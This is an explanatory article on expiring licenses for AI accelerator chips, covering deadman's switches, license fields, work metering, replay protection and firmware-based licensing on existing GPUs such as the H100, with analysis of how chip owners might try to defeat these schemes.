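# Expiring licenses and fail-closed designs for AI chips whose owner is the attacker

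## Why a chip would need a renewable license, and who would try to break it

An expiring license for an AI chip is a digitally signed message that permits one particular chip to do a stated amount of further work. Once the chip has done that work, it stops or slows to a small fraction of its normal speed until its owner obtains another license. These chips are accelerators, which specialize in the large parallel calculations that train and run AI models. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia sells to data centers. The idea of expiring licenses comes from compute governance, a branch of AI policy that tries to regulate AI through the hardware it runs on.

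Hardware is attractive to regulators because chips, unlike data and algorithms, can't be copied at almost no cost. High-end data center AI chips are also rare. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) estimates that they made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced, as of 2023. A frontier developer, however, may train on more than 100,000 of them.

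Export controls act on a chip once, at the sale. After that, the buyer can resell it, a thief can steal it, or a smuggler can carry it across a border. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reported in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) that smuggling was already under way. An expiring license would extend the regulator's control past the sale. Petrie (2024) argued in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* that a stolen chip would soon stop working, and that a smuggler would have to file false applications to keep chips working.

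The other use for renewable licenses is in treaties. Inside one country, a government can rely on cloud companies to report what their customers do. But as Petrie and Aarne (2025) point out in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, two rival states may have no company or inspector that both would trust with such a detailed view of their AI programs. If each renewal required fresh evidence of compliance, each state would have some assurance about what the other's chips will do next month, as well as what they did last month.

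### Signatures, firmware and the deadman's switch

Renewable licenses depend on digital signatures. The authorizer, who issues the licenses, generates two mathematically linked numbers, a private key and a public key. The authorizer uses the private key to compute a signature from the text of a license. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the text, and changing even one digit of the license makes the check fail. The public key is of no practical use for producing signatures, so an owner who reads it out of the chip still cannot forge licenses. But an owner who can replace it with his own public key can sign any license he likes, so designers have to put the key where he cannot change it.

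Accelerators already protect their firmware, the low-level code that controls the chip's basic functions, with a start-up check called secure boot. The chip verifies that the firmware carries the manufacturer's signature before running it. A license check also requires the chip to hold current permission from the authorizer.

A chip that needs permission to run must be designed either to keep working or to stop when that permission is missing. Electric door locks involve the same choice. A fire exit held shut by an electromagnet fails open, because the door is released when the power goes out. A strong-room lock fails closed, because it uses current to hold back a spring-loaded bolt, which locks the door when the power goes out. Which design is better depends on whether a door wrongly open or wrongly shut does more harm. An ordinary accelerator fails open in this sense, since it keeps computing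 whether or not any outside authority approves of its owner.

An "off" command kept in reserve for emergencies works only if it reaches the chip. An owner who expects the command can unplug the network cable or put the machines in a shielded room at an undisclosed address, and the chips will keep running because they stop only when told to. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives this as the reason for a deadman's switch, named after the handle that a train driver has to hold down to keep the train moving. A chip with such a switch stops unless its license is renewed. The regulator no longer needs to find the chip, because the owner has to request each renewal, and an owner who unplugs the cable can't receive one.

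None of this requires the chip to be online. Petrie imagined the owner of disconnected chips sending the chips' identification numbers to the regulator by email or through a web portal, and in his later paper he also allows for carrying the messages by hand on storage devices. Such a scheme is usually called offline licensing.

A deadman's switch is slow, though, because the authorizer can withhold the next license but cannot recall the allowance already on the chip. The example license in Petrie's 2024 paper permits 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles. If the chip runs at 1.5 billion cycles per second, that allowance lasts between seven and eight days of continuous use. An owner who has stockpiled licenses can keep running for longer. Shorter allowances would speed up withdrawal, but they would also make it more likely that a lost connection or a delay in issuing licenses halts users who have done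 nothing wrong. Petrie suggests that licenses last for days, to leave time to restore communications.

Designers can also choose how strictly a chip fails closed. Petrie's chips halt outright. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a scheme from the research organization RAND in which an unlicensed GPU falls back to 1 percent of its performance. This is gentler on an honest user who renews late, but it leaves someone with 100,000 unlicensed chips the raw throughput of 1,000 licensed ones. That figure is again illustrative and ignores the losses from spreading work over so many slow machines.

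### Where the designs came from

The US Department of Commerce revised its export controls on AI chips in October 2023 and, in the same document, requested proposals for technical mechanisms to support them. Two reports in January 2024 set out the idea of licensing. In one, for CNAS, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed putting a hardened security module on every high-performance data center AI chip. The module would block the chip unless it had valid firmware and, where the rules required one, an up-to-date operating license. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues wrote the other report, for RAND. In their summary of the RAND report, O'Gara and colleagues list three parts that any such scheme needs: a license, a meter that records how much the chip has done, and a way to throttle the chip when the permitted amount runs out.

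Much of this already existed in commercial products. Through Intel On Demand, Intel sells licenses that unlock functions on processors its customers already own. But a company that pays for a feature is unlikely to try hard to break the license, and CNAS said that manufacturers do not typically design these commercial technologies to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need at least 18 months, and perhaps four years, to achieve adequate security.

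James Petrie then worked out the simplest version he could, a firmware update for existing chips, and conceded that physical attacks could defeat it. David "davidad" Dalrymple's concept of a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, began a more ambitious line of work. A flexHEG pairs the accelerator with a second processor that checks compliance, and seals both inside an enclosure that reacts to intrusion. The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) set the goal that nobody could bypass the check, even by highly sophisticated physical tampering, without permanently ruining the device. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues published an interim report, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2024), the same month, and a three-part study followed in April 2025.

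That study received funding from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public funder. Its first part, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), still aims to resist states but says that early versions may have to compromise on security. It also includes its own deadman's switch, which would stop a chip that missed a regular firmware update, due perhaps every three months. Later in 2025, Petrie published his embedded off-switch design, which spreads thousands of small license-checking circuits across the chip so that an attacker has no single point to attack.

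These are still mostly designs on paper. The flexHEG memo expressed hope for compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. In April 2026, Ansari graded twenty hardware mechanisms for readiness and classed hardware off-switches and hardware-enforced licensing as still requiring research and development. Ansari defines that class as technically plausible but without working prototypes.

### Covert and overt owners

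How secure a chip is depends on who is attacking it. CNAS uses "adversary" for anyone who tries to get around the mechanism, including rival states and companies evading a rule. Three classifications of adversaries are in use, and their categories do not match.

| Source | Attacker | Means | Attitude to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Minimally adversarial | Spends little | Very averse |
| CNAS | Covertly adversarial | Spends substantially | Wants to avoid it |
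| CNAS | Openly adversarial | Spends very heavily | Indifferent |
| Petrie | Clandestine non-state project | About $1 billion and real hardware expertise | Must stay hidden |
| Petrie | Nation-state | Physical access, expert tooling, perhaps a hand in chip manufacture and secret code-breaking knowledge | Acts openly |
| Ansari | Tier 1, commercial actor | Mostly weak firmware protection and flaws in the license logic | Not specified |
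| Ansari | Tier 2, well-resourced non-state actor | Selective physical attacks with commercially available tools | Not specified |
| Ansari | Tier 3, nation-state | Specialized semiconductor laboratories; sabotage of the supply chain | Assumed to matter |

CNAS links how much an attacker will spend to how little it minds being discovered, but the two can vary independently. A gang with one stolen rack has little money and no reputation to protect, while a government that has signed a treaty may have an enormous budget and a lot to hide. The main attacker Petrie considers is covert, has $1 billion, and aims to unlock chips at scale. His security goal is to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more, so losing a handful would not count as failure. He calls the nation-state his "ambitious" threat model, indicating that he does not promise to stop one.

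Ansari sorts attackers into tiers by who they are, which causes a problem in the top tier, states. Ansari argues that protection against a state need not be perfect as long as tampering leaves evidence for inspectors to find, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency looks for signs of diverted nuclear material. This is persuasive for a state that wants to remain in the agreement. But evidence won't deter a state that has expelled the inspectors, and its laboratories are still as capable as before.

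Petrie and Aarne make a better distinction, based on whether the attacker needs to hide. In their terms, applied to the people who hold the chips, a covert owner must conceal any tampering because he would lose something if it were discovered, such as future chips, a treaty or his liberty. An overt owner does not care who sees it. Either may have the money and skill of anyone from a small firm to a great power, but a defense that works against one may not work against the other. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) distinguishes the two defenses for AI chips. Tamper-evident hardware makes manipulation detectable afterwards, while tamper-responsive hardware reacts at once by erasing the secrets on the chip or destroying itself.

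Tamper evidence can deter an owner who tampers secretly, provided somebody inspects the chips. Against an owner who tampers openly, the only useful defenses are a chip that responds to tampering or one so hard to alter that it isn't worth the effort. Petrie and Aarne conclude that tamper evidence is enough to verify what chips have done, since nobody could then tamper with large numbers of them unnoticed. A promise about what chips will do in future needs one of the stronger defenses, because the owner could otherwise break it later by disabling the mechanism.

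An owner can also switch from covert to open violation. A government might accept inspections for five years and then withdraw, keeping the chips and whatever its engineers had quietly learned. A license scheme that binds only covert owners would stop working once the government withdrew.

### What possession gives the owner

Chip security has mostly protected users' secrets from outsiders. O'Gara and colleagues observe that with licensing, the users themselves may be the attackers, so much of the existing protection guards against the wrong people. Ansari notes that makers of confidential computing, hardware features that keep a cloud customer's data private from the cloud company, generally treat sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope.

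A hacker on a network can only send messages through the connections the chip offers, and a software patch may block the attack. An owner controls everything around the chip, including its power supply. According to Petrie and Aarne, briefly disturbing the voltage during secure boot can make an unprotected chip's signature check pass when it should fail, so the chip runs firmware that its manufacturer never approved. An owner can also switch the power off, which would disable an alarm that depended on it. The flexHEG memo therefore calls for an internal power source, such as batteries, and suggests a deadman's switch for the tamper protection itself, in the form of a self-destruct charge that goes off if its current stops.

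If licenses expired on a calendar date, an owner could try feeding the chip a false date, which is one reason to meter work done instead of days elapsed. But an owner could also try to interfere with the meter's signal wires. Petrie accepts that this is hard to prevent in general, and proposes comparing several meters and canceling the remaining allowance if they disagree. Temperature also matters, because designers guarantee a circuit's behavior only within a certain range. Outside that range, calculations may go wrong, and chilled memory can hold its contents for longer after the power goes off, which is a problem for a defense that relies on erasing keys.

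A subtler attack is to roll back the chip's memory. If a chip records used licenses in ordinary rewritable memory, the owner can save a copy of the record, use a license, and then restore the copy so that the license looks unused. Signing the record does not prevent this, because the restored copy still has a valid signature. Petrie's solution is a counter that can only go up, which is one reason firmware licensing depends so heavily on what secure memory a chip has.

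Outside monitoring could limit what the owner can do to a chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists untrusted surroundings among the severe, unsolved problems of on-chip verification, and suggests countering physical attacks with physical monitoring, such as tamper-evident security cameras. Cameras would make secret tampering harder, but an owner willing to tamper openly would take them down. The paper also warns that correcting a flaw in the hardware itself could mean replacing millions of expensive chips, so a defender may be stuck with a mistake for years.

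Finally, the owner has time and chips to spare. He can experiment in his own laboratory without interruption, and a failed experiment loses him only the chip. For illustration, someone with 10,000 accelerators can wreck 100 of them and lose 1 percent of his stock. What he gains depends on whether what he learns applies to the other chips. If he finds a flaw in the shared firmware, he can exploit it on the remaining 9,900 at almost no further cost. Petrie thinks this kind of scalable attack is the most important to prevent. If he recovers only a secret unique to each wrecked chip, he must repeat the same work on every chip that remains.

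## How a license is requested, checked and used up

A license cycle starts when a chip's owner asks permission for more work and ends when the chip has done that work. Petrie's 2024 firmware design describes the whole cycle. His 2025 embedded design changes how the request starts, mainly to stop owners from using a license twice.

### One license, from request to expiry

To request licenses for 1,000 chips, a company reads the ID number off each chip and sends the list to the authorizer, which may also ask where the chips are and what they are for. If the authorizer approves, it writes a small license file for each chip and signs each file with its private key. Petrie suggests that the chipmaker could deliver the files from its existing servers. The chipmaker could not approve requests itself, because it would not hold the authorizer's key.

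License delivery needs little protection. An eavesdropper who copies a license can't use it to run a different chip, and any edit invalidates the signature. But a hostile network can still lose or delay the license, and a long enough delay stops the chip.

After secure boot verifies the firmware at startup, the chip checks its local memory for a license. It checks again each time its allowance runs out. The chip accepts a license only if it names that chip, has a higher license ID than any the chip has used, grants a sensible amount of work, and has a valid signature under the authorizer's public key. The firmware contains this key, so the chipmaker's signature on the firmware also protects the key from alteration.

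The chip then records the license ID as used before adding the amount of work to its allowance. If the power fails between the two steps, an honest owner loses one license. If the order were reversed, an owner who could block the recording step would get the work and still have an unused license. O'Gara and colleagues warn designers about attacks of this kind, in which a deliberately timed power cut leaves the chip's permanent records wrong.

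From then on, the chip subtracts from the allowance as it runs. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip halts and checks its memory for another license. If it finds one, work resumes almost immediately, which is why Petrie would like chips to hold several. If it finds none, it sends an error message requesting more and does no further computation until one arrives.

### What each field prevents

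Petrie's license is a very short document. It has three fields and a signature, and each blocks a different kind of cheating.

| Part of the license | What the chip checks | Misuse it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Chip ID | It matches the ID stored in the chip | Running thousands of chips on one license |
| License ID | It is higher than any ID already used | Using one license repeatedly on the same chip |
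| Amount of work | It is a reasonable number, for example not negative | Turning one approval into permanent permission |
| Signature | It fits the text and the authorizer's public key | Writing one's own licenses, or editing real ones |

The owner must be able to read a chip's ID to apply for a license, but must not be able to change it. An owner who could copy one chip's ID onto 1,000 others could run them all on one license. If a chip has no ID, Petrie proposes that it generate a random one and store it in protected memory.

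A chip must accept a license only if its ID is higher than the last one used, as Petrie's rule requires. O'Gara and colleagues describe a chip that rejects any ID lower than the last one used. Read literally, that rule would let an owner reuse the last license, because its ID is not lower. Petrie's rule also means that an owner has to use his licenses in order. If he loads number 12 before number 11, he can never use number 11.

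The license has no field for the type of work, so a chip licensed for weather forecasting could equally well train a language model. Petrie accepts this because his 2024 design is meant only to switch chips on or off.

### Why the chip counts work and not days

An expiry date is useful only if the chip can determine the current date. A chip that has been without power for a month can't measure how long it was off unless it has a clock with its own battery or gets the time from outside. The owner can tamper with the battery, or hold back a genuine, signed time message and deliver it weeks late. O'Gara and colleagues think a secure clock might be possible if it corrected constantly for temperature and pressure, and if the chip deleted its keys when the sensors gave abnormal readings. But they leave open how to stop an owner from speeding the clock up or slowing it down.

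If a license limits clock cycles rather than elapsed time, the chip's owner has much less reason to tamper with the clock. Petrie's example license of 10<sup>15</sup> cycles lasts 6.8 days at 1.7 billion cycles per second. An owner who halves the clock speed can stretch the license to 13.6 days, but the chip then works at half the speed and does the same total amount of work.

The drawback is that an idle chip can keep its allowance. In Petrie's 2025 design, the chip subtracts one unit for each authorized operation, so the allowance does not shrink while the chip is idle, as long as it has power. The 2024 design counts clock cycles, so an idle chip would keep its allowance only if the counter stops while the chip waits for work. In both designs, a license file that the owner has not yet loaded keeps its value. An authorizer that refuses the next renewal therefore knows the most work the chip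 can still do, but not when the chip will do it. The owner could save the remaining allowance for a year and use it in a crisis.

### Which work to count

Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they track running time closely. However, they are a crude measure of work, because a cycle in which the chip is mostly waiting for data counts the same as one in which it is multiplying large matrices. A newer chip may also do far more in each cycle, so an authorizer would have to set a different number of cycles for each chip model.

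Counting arithmetic operations comes closer to what the law measures. Ansari notes that the European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. But a chip has several kinds of arithmetic unit. O'Gara and colleagues, adapting a list from RAND, separately list floating-point units, which handle high-accuracy matrix multiplication, and integer units, which handle high-speed matrix multiplication. If a chip metered only its floating-point units, its owner could move as much of the calculation as possible to the integer units.

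A third candidate for metering is the volume of data that passes between the chip and its memory, including model weights, intermediate results and training data. This would undercount a program that fetches data once and reuses it many times inside the chip. Programmers already write code this way because it runs faster, so owners would use up less of their license by doing something they already want to do.

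Many current chips already measure their own usage. Nvidia's H100 has counters for arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses, power and traffic between chips, according to Ansari. Engineers built these counters for debugging, and Ansari rates them the weakest basis for metering against a hostile owner because firmware interfaces expose them. O'Gara and colleagues point out that users can reset such counters. A licensing meter would have to prevent resets except when they are permitted, such as at a renewal.

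Intel came close to selling a commercial version. Its On Demand program included meter certificates for a plan that charged by use, and Phoronix's *Intel On Demand Driver Ready To Activate Your Licensed CPU Features* reported that Linux was gaining the ability to read them. The program now seems to be over, so advocates of chip licensing can no longer cite it as an active business. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reported that the project's public code repository was archived in November 2025, and HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* noted that Intel's newer Granite Rapids processors lack the feature. Neither report suggests that customers had defeated the licenses.

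An owner who makes the meter undercount doesn't need to forge anything. If the meter missed nine cycles in every ten, a 6.8-day license would last 68 days at full speed. Petrie's cross-check between several meters guards against this. Two clocks on the same chip should keep a nearly constant ratio, so the chip could detect if one slowed down and the other did not. Meters that count different things can be checked against each other only more loosely. For example, a chip can perform only so many operations per cycle, so an operation count above that limit means the cycle counter has missed cycles. But legitimate programs vary widely in how much arithmetic they do per byte of memory traffic, so a check that required a fixed ratio would raise many false alarms.

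A mismatch cancels the rest of the allowance, because without some penalty the owner could keep experimenting until he found a method that worked. But a false alarm from a faulty sensor could also make an honest owner lose most of a week's allowance.

The chip must also compare the meter with the allowance often, and the owner must not be able to avoid the check. Petrie notes that a program might use the chip without ever triggering the comparison. He would tie the check to an operation that happens constantly and is hard to disable.

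### Two ways to stop a license from working twice

A used license still has a valid signature, so checking the signature doesn't stop an owner from using the license again. Petrie describes two ways the chip could prevent reuse. It can keep a permanent record of used licenses, or it can issue a new random number for each license and accept only a license made for that number.

A permanent record needs memory that survives a power cut and that the owner can't set back. Many chips have a little of this in the form of eFuses, tiny links that a chip can change once and never restore. The simplest counter uses up one link for each license. Petrie guesses that an existing chip might have "10s or 100s of unused bits" of this kind. With 100 spare bits, the chip could accept one license every 18 days for five years. Petrie's example license permits 10<sup>15</sup> cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles per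 second, 100 of these licenses would run out after 681 days of continuous running, so each would have to permit about 2.7 times as much work for the supply to last five years.

At one bit per renewal, renewing a license daily for five years takes 1,825 bits, which Petrie rounds up to 2,000 in his 2025 paper. A chip with only 100 spare bits couldn't practically support this, but designers of a new chip could include enough bits from the start. Writing these bits may require a high voltage from elsewhere on the chip, and Petrie concedes that an attacker might be able to disable that supply. A safe design would therefore have to confirm that the bit had changed before allowing any work.

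The random-number defense needs no permanent record. The chip generates a random number, called a nonce, and the owner sends it to the authorizer, who signs a license that works only for that nonce. After accepting the license, the chip generates a new nonce, so the old license no longer works. Petrie suggested this in 2024 for chips without secure memory and made it the main method in his 2025 design, where each of a chip's many security blocks generates its own nonce.

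This works as long as nonces don't repeat. Petrie's nonces are 128 bits long, so there are 2<sup>128</sup> (about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>) possible values. If authorizers have already issued *N* licenses, the chance that a new nonce repeats an earlier one is about *N* / 2<sup>128</sup>. Petrie takes *N* to be 36 trillion and gets a chance of about 10<sup>-25</sup>.

His count of licenses contains a slip. He multiplies 1,000 blocks per chip by a million chips, two licenses per block per day, and 1,825 days, which gives 3.65 trillion. His total of 36 trillion requires 10,000 blocks per chip, a number he uses elsewhere in the paper. The slip makes no practical difference, since the smaller count only lowers the odds of a match to about 10<sup>-26</sup>. Even an owner with a copy of every license ever issued could not realistically find a match by generating nonces. With 10,000 chips of 10,000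 blocks each, and every block producing one nonce per second, the owner would need about three billion years to expect a single match.

That calculation assumes that the numbers are random. If an owner could interfere with the generators so that they produced only a million different values, he could save every license he received and would soon have one to match most of those values. Petrie proposes combining several sources of randomness, so that the result stays unpredictable if at least one of them is sound.

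A random nonce also does not show which chip it came from. Petrie's main 2025 design keeps no secrets on the chip, so an attacker has none to extract, but the chip also has no key to sign a request with. An owner could submit nonces from smuggled chips and claim they came from approved ones. If the authorizer limited the licenses per approved chip, the owner would gain no extra work overall, but the work could take place somewhere the authorizer never agreed to. Including a chip ID in the signed text, as the 2024 license does, would prevent this, but each block would then need a reliable way to read its chip's ID.

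### Power cuts and stockpiles

In both of Petrie's designs, a chip that loses power loses the rest of its allowance. An honest owner who restarts a chip at a random point in a 6.8-day license will lose 3.4 days' worth of work on average. Saving the balance and restoring it after the restart would avoid this loss, but it would also allow the rollback attack, in which the owner restores an old, full balance whenever the current one runs low.

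O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a small capacitor could store enough energy for a chip to copy its count of work done into permanent memory as the power fails. Without the capacitor, the chip could save its count at intervals, perhaps hourly, since constant writing would wear out the memory. But if the owner cut the power after 59 minutes, that work would go uncounted, and he could do the same after every restart. They also suggest that the chip add a fixed amount to its count each time it starts. If that amount is at least as large as an hour's work, the owner always loses by cutting the power.

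Restarts also use up a limited counter. A chip with 100 one-time bits that restarts every ten days, and takes a new license each time, will run out of bits after 1,000 days. It then cannot accept another license, even if its owner has followed every rule.

The nonce method has no such limit, but every restart requires a new exchange with the authorizer. An owner who loses power during a network failure can't restart his chips until he finds another way to carry the messages. With stored counters, he could load a license he already had.

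The same convenience lets owners stockpile licenses. Suppose an authorizer issues a license of 10<sup>15</sup> cycles for each chip every week, and the owner uses only half of them. After a year he has 26 unused licenses per chip. If the authorizer then refuses to renew, he can run all his chips at full speed for about 177 days. Petrie proposes that before owners receive new licenses, they prove through a signed report from each chip that they have used their old ones. O'Gara and colleagues suggest putting a clock on the chip so that a license has to be activated before a certain date, which brings back the problem of protecting the clock.

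Nonces make license files harder to hoard, because each file works for only one nonce. But the owner can still build up a balance inside the chip, since every accepted license adds to the allowance. The owner could also claim that a power cut erased the balance and ask for a replacement. The authorizer cannot check this claim from the nonce, which is only a random number. A maximum balance fixed in the circuit would limit both tricks.

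### Stopping or slowing down

Petrie's chips stop when the allowance runs out, while chips under the RAND scheme slow to 1 percent of their licensed speed. An owner with 10,000 expired chips under that scheme would keep the raw throughput of 100 licensed ones for as long as the chips lasted. That is probably too slow for frontier training, but it may be enough to run a finished model for a few users.

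If a chip slows down instead of stopping when its license expires, an operator who renews late could still save unfinished work and run diagnostic tools. This helps less in a large training run, where chips usually have to exchange results at every step, so one chip at 1 percent speed can hold up thousands of others. The operator would have to remove the slow chip from the job, just as he would a stopped one.

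O'Gara and colleagues note that a chip could restrict only one capability, such as memory transfers, when its license expires. The owner would then look for work that makes little use of that capability. A full halt avoids this problem and gives inspectors a simpler test, since if an expired chip computes anything, something is wrong with it.

### How long a license should last

Whether a renewal is refused or the network connection fails, the chip receives no new license. A chip that can keep working through a three-day outage can therefore also keep working for three days after a refusal, whatever the renewal period.

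Suppose an owner may renew whenever his reserve falls to *R* days of full-speed work, and each license adds *T* days. If the network fails just as a renewal comes due, he has *R* days to fix it. If the authorizer decides to refuse him just after a renewal, he has *R* + *T* days left, so a longer renewal period lets the chip run longer after that decision. The following figures are illustrative and assume that chips run continuously and never lose power.

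| Each license adds | Reserve at renewal | Outage tolerated | Longest use after refusal | Renewals in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3 days | 3 days | 4 days | 1,825 |
| 7 days | 3 days | 3 days | 10 days | About 260 |
| 18 days | 3 days | 3 days | 21 days | About 100 |
| 7 days | 14 days | 14 days | 21 days | About 260 |

An owner who is refused a new license can do as much computing with an 18-day license and a small reserve as with a weekly license and a large reserve, but the 18-day license gives honest owners far less protection against outages. Short licenses with a separate reserve are therefore better if the chip can handle the number of renewals, which a chip with only 100 one-time bits can't.

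Frequent renewal also burdens the authorizer. With one license per chip, daily renewal for a million chips takes about 12 signatures per second, which is easy. If each chip has 10,000 blocks that all need their own license, it takes about 116,000 per second. More blocks also mean the owner has to send more data. Petrie estimates that a chip's nonces total about 10 kilobytes, which is roughly consistent with 1,000 blocks, but 10,000 blocks would need 160 kilobytes. Operators of isolated data centers may already worry about what else could leave the building in those messages.

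The right period also depends on how many chips the owner has. If each chip performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, an illustrative figure, 10,000 chips would need 11.6 days to reach the AI Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A weekly license with a three-day reserve would run out just before then. A company with 100,000 chips would reach the threshold in 28 hours, and could pass it twice over on the three-day reserve alone. Real training runs fall short of a chip's peak speed, which would lengthen both times but leave the tenfold difference between the two owners. Petrie's advice to let licenses last for days is reasonable for a modest data center. For the largest ones, an authorizer that wanted to be able to stop a training run partway through would have to allow a much smaller reserve, and accept that a network failure of a few hours could also stop the chips.

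## Licensing by firmware on existing chips

The quickest way to add a license check to an AI chip is to put it in the firmware, which the manufacturer can still change after the chip leaves the factory. Petrie's 2024 design takes this approach. He wanted a scheme that a chipmaker could deploy within a year, ideally to chips already in data centers, and later move to better hardware. The license format would stay the same, so the authorizer could keep using the approval process it set up for the firmware version when chips with stronger protection arrived, perhaps two to four years later.

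Firmware is a safer place for the license check than ordinary software. An owner can delete or replace any program on his server's main processor, but an accelerator with secure boot runs only firmware that its manufacturer has signed. Firmware also runs on the accelerator itself, and Petrie and Aarne point out that signals inside a chip are harder to tamper with than signals between components. But a firmware update can't add physical protection, so the check has to rely on the security the chip already has, which engineers designed for other purposes.

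### What the update depends on

Secure boot prevents the owner from running his own firmware without the license check, but he can still reload the manufacturer's last release from before licensing began, because that release has a genuine signature. Rollback protection defends against this. Each release carries a version number, and the chip refuses any release numbered below a stored minimum, which it keeps in memory whose value can only increase. Suppose release 12 is the first with a license check. A chip whose stored minimum is 11 will run either release 11 or release 12. Once the minimum rises to 12, the chip will never run release 11 again.

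Somebody has to raise that minimum, and installing release 12 may not do it. Petrie would have the factory raise it on new chips and ask owners to raise it on the chips they already have. The authorizer would then ask for proof through remote attestation, in which the chip signs a report about its own state. Petrie ranks attestation as medium in importance, which seems too low for chips already sold. Without it, an authorizer would have to inspect each chip or take the owner's word that the old firmware no longer works.

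Licensing also needs a chip ID that the owner can't change and, unless it relies on nonces, memory that he can't rewrite.

### What is known about the H100

Petrie looked for these features in Nvidia's H100, a widely used data center GPU. According to its product brief, a component called the CEC authenticates the GPU's firmware before the GPU can boot. The CEC also provides rollback protection and revocation of signing keys. Petrie reasoned that a chip can't enforce a minimum firmware version without somewhere safe to store it, so the H100 must already have secure memory. He concluded that the H100 probably has every feature he ranks as highly important, though he could not tell how much of the secure memory was still free.

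The location of the memory that records used licenses also matters. The brief describes the CEC as a device that lets the GPU start, which suggests a separate component on the circuit board. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), an Nvidia white paper, describes two layers of checking. An external microcontroller, which Nvidia introduced with the previous generation, checks whether the firmware has been revoked. Inside the H100, a root of trust (the hardware on which all later checks depend) verifies that Nvidia signed the firmware. If the record of used licenses had to go in the external component, an owner could try to interfere with the wires between that component and the GPU without opening the GPU.

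Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), at IBM and Ohio State University, have since worked out more of the start-up sequence. For *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, they modified Nvidia's open-source drivers to observe how the drivers communicate with the GPU, and compared the results with Nvidia's patents. A small security processor on the GPU starts early. The driver on the host computer then sends it further firmware images, and the security processor checks Nvidia's signatures before running them. One of these images manages the GPU's start-up and resources, so it would be a natural place for a license check.

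Gu and colleagues also report that Nvidia burns a unique identity key into each H100 during manufacture, and that only one engine on the GPU can read it. The matching public key could serve as the chip ID. An owner could look up this ID to request a license but could not make another GPU prove that it had the same ID.

| Requirement | Public evidence for the H100 | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
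| Secure boot | Nvidia says the GPU runs only firmware it has signed | How well the check withstands electrical faults |
| Rollback protection | The product brief lists it | Whether an authorizer could verify the stored minimum remotely |
| Memory the owner can't rewrite | Rollback protection implies it | Where it is and how much is free |
| Fixed chip ID | Each GPU has a unique key in its fuses | Whether licensing firmware could use the key |

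Outsiders can't easily settle the open questions because most of the relevant firmware is closed. Gu and colleagues also found that Nvidia's public diagrams label security engines without explaining much of what they do. A talk at an Nvidia conference assigns attestation to a different engine than Nvidia's patents do. Only Nvidia can sign the update, so Nvidia would have to write it. Petrie wanted the result tested by independent auditors and by people hired to attack it, since a chipmaker may care more about keeping costs low and avoiding disruption to customers than about security.

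### Declining the update

A chip with old firmware has no license check, so its owner can avoid licensing by not installing the update. On an H100, the owner would also have to keep a compatible older driver, because the driver supplies some of the firmware at each start. Over time the owner would miss bug fixes and support for new software, but the chips would keep working.

Petrie suggested several ways to get owners to install the update. A government could require it by law. If it could not, the US Department of Commerce could make the update a condition of keeping an owner's "presumption of approval" for future chip purchases, and the manufacturer could make it a condition of the warranty. Owners would send attestation reports to prove that they had installed the update.

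These penalties work on owners who still want something from the manufacturer or the US government, such as a cloud company that buys new GPUs every year. Someone with a warehouse of smuggled GPUs has no lawful purchases to protect and probably never had a warranty. The update would therefore reach most of the chips whose owners already cooperate, but miss the ones that matter most for export controls.

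On new chips, however, the factory can install the licensing firmware and raise the minimum version before the sale. This could save years compared with a hardware redesign. Petrie and Aarne guess that adding new hardware to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years. They also cite an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that a generation of accelerators remains useful for frontier development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor goes on sale. Installing firmware at the factory avoids most of the redesign, but unlicensed older chips would still be worth having for several years.

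The chipmaker needs a reason to cooperate too. The main incentive Petrie proposed was access to customers whom export controls would otherwise block it from selling to. He also suggested relaxing the controls on licensed chips if outside researchers failed to find serious flaws. To encourage them to look, he proposed a program of cash rewards, perhaps run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. This is sensible because it gives the company a commercial interest in making the license hard to break. Without it, the company would profit from selling more chips whether or not the license worked.

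Petrie thought that a chipmaker could build a proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six, and deploy it within twelve months in the best case. He called the development times rough because he had no access to the chips' internal designs. His estimates assume a willing company, and there is little to check them against. Well over twelve months later, Ansari rated hardware-enforced licensing as still lacking a prototype, though a chipmaker may have built one privately.

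Ansari's grades suggest that programming was never the main obstacle. Ansari rates licensing that builds on the security features of existing commercial chips as "near-term", meaning it needs engineering but no fundamental research. Licensing that must resist a state with physical access has a lower rating, "requires R&D". Petrie's timetable applies to the easier task.

### Where a single failure is enough

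Every part of firmware licensing depends on the chip running genuine firmware. An owner who gets one modified image to run can leave out the code that does the checks, so he doesn't have to forge a license, reset a counter or slow down a meter.

One way to do this is to find a flaw in a genuine release. Suppose release 13 contains a bug that lets the owner skip the license check. The manufacturer fixes it in release 14 and asks everyone to update and raise the minimum version. A hostile owner keeps release 13, which is still correctly signed and which his chips will accept indefinitely. The authorizer can refuse to license any chip that has not moved to release 14, but the owner no longer needs licenses. Petrie proposes testing each release thoroughly before publishing it. The testing would have to catch every such bug over the whole life of the product, since any chip whose owner stopped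 updating at a flawed release would permanently escape licensing.

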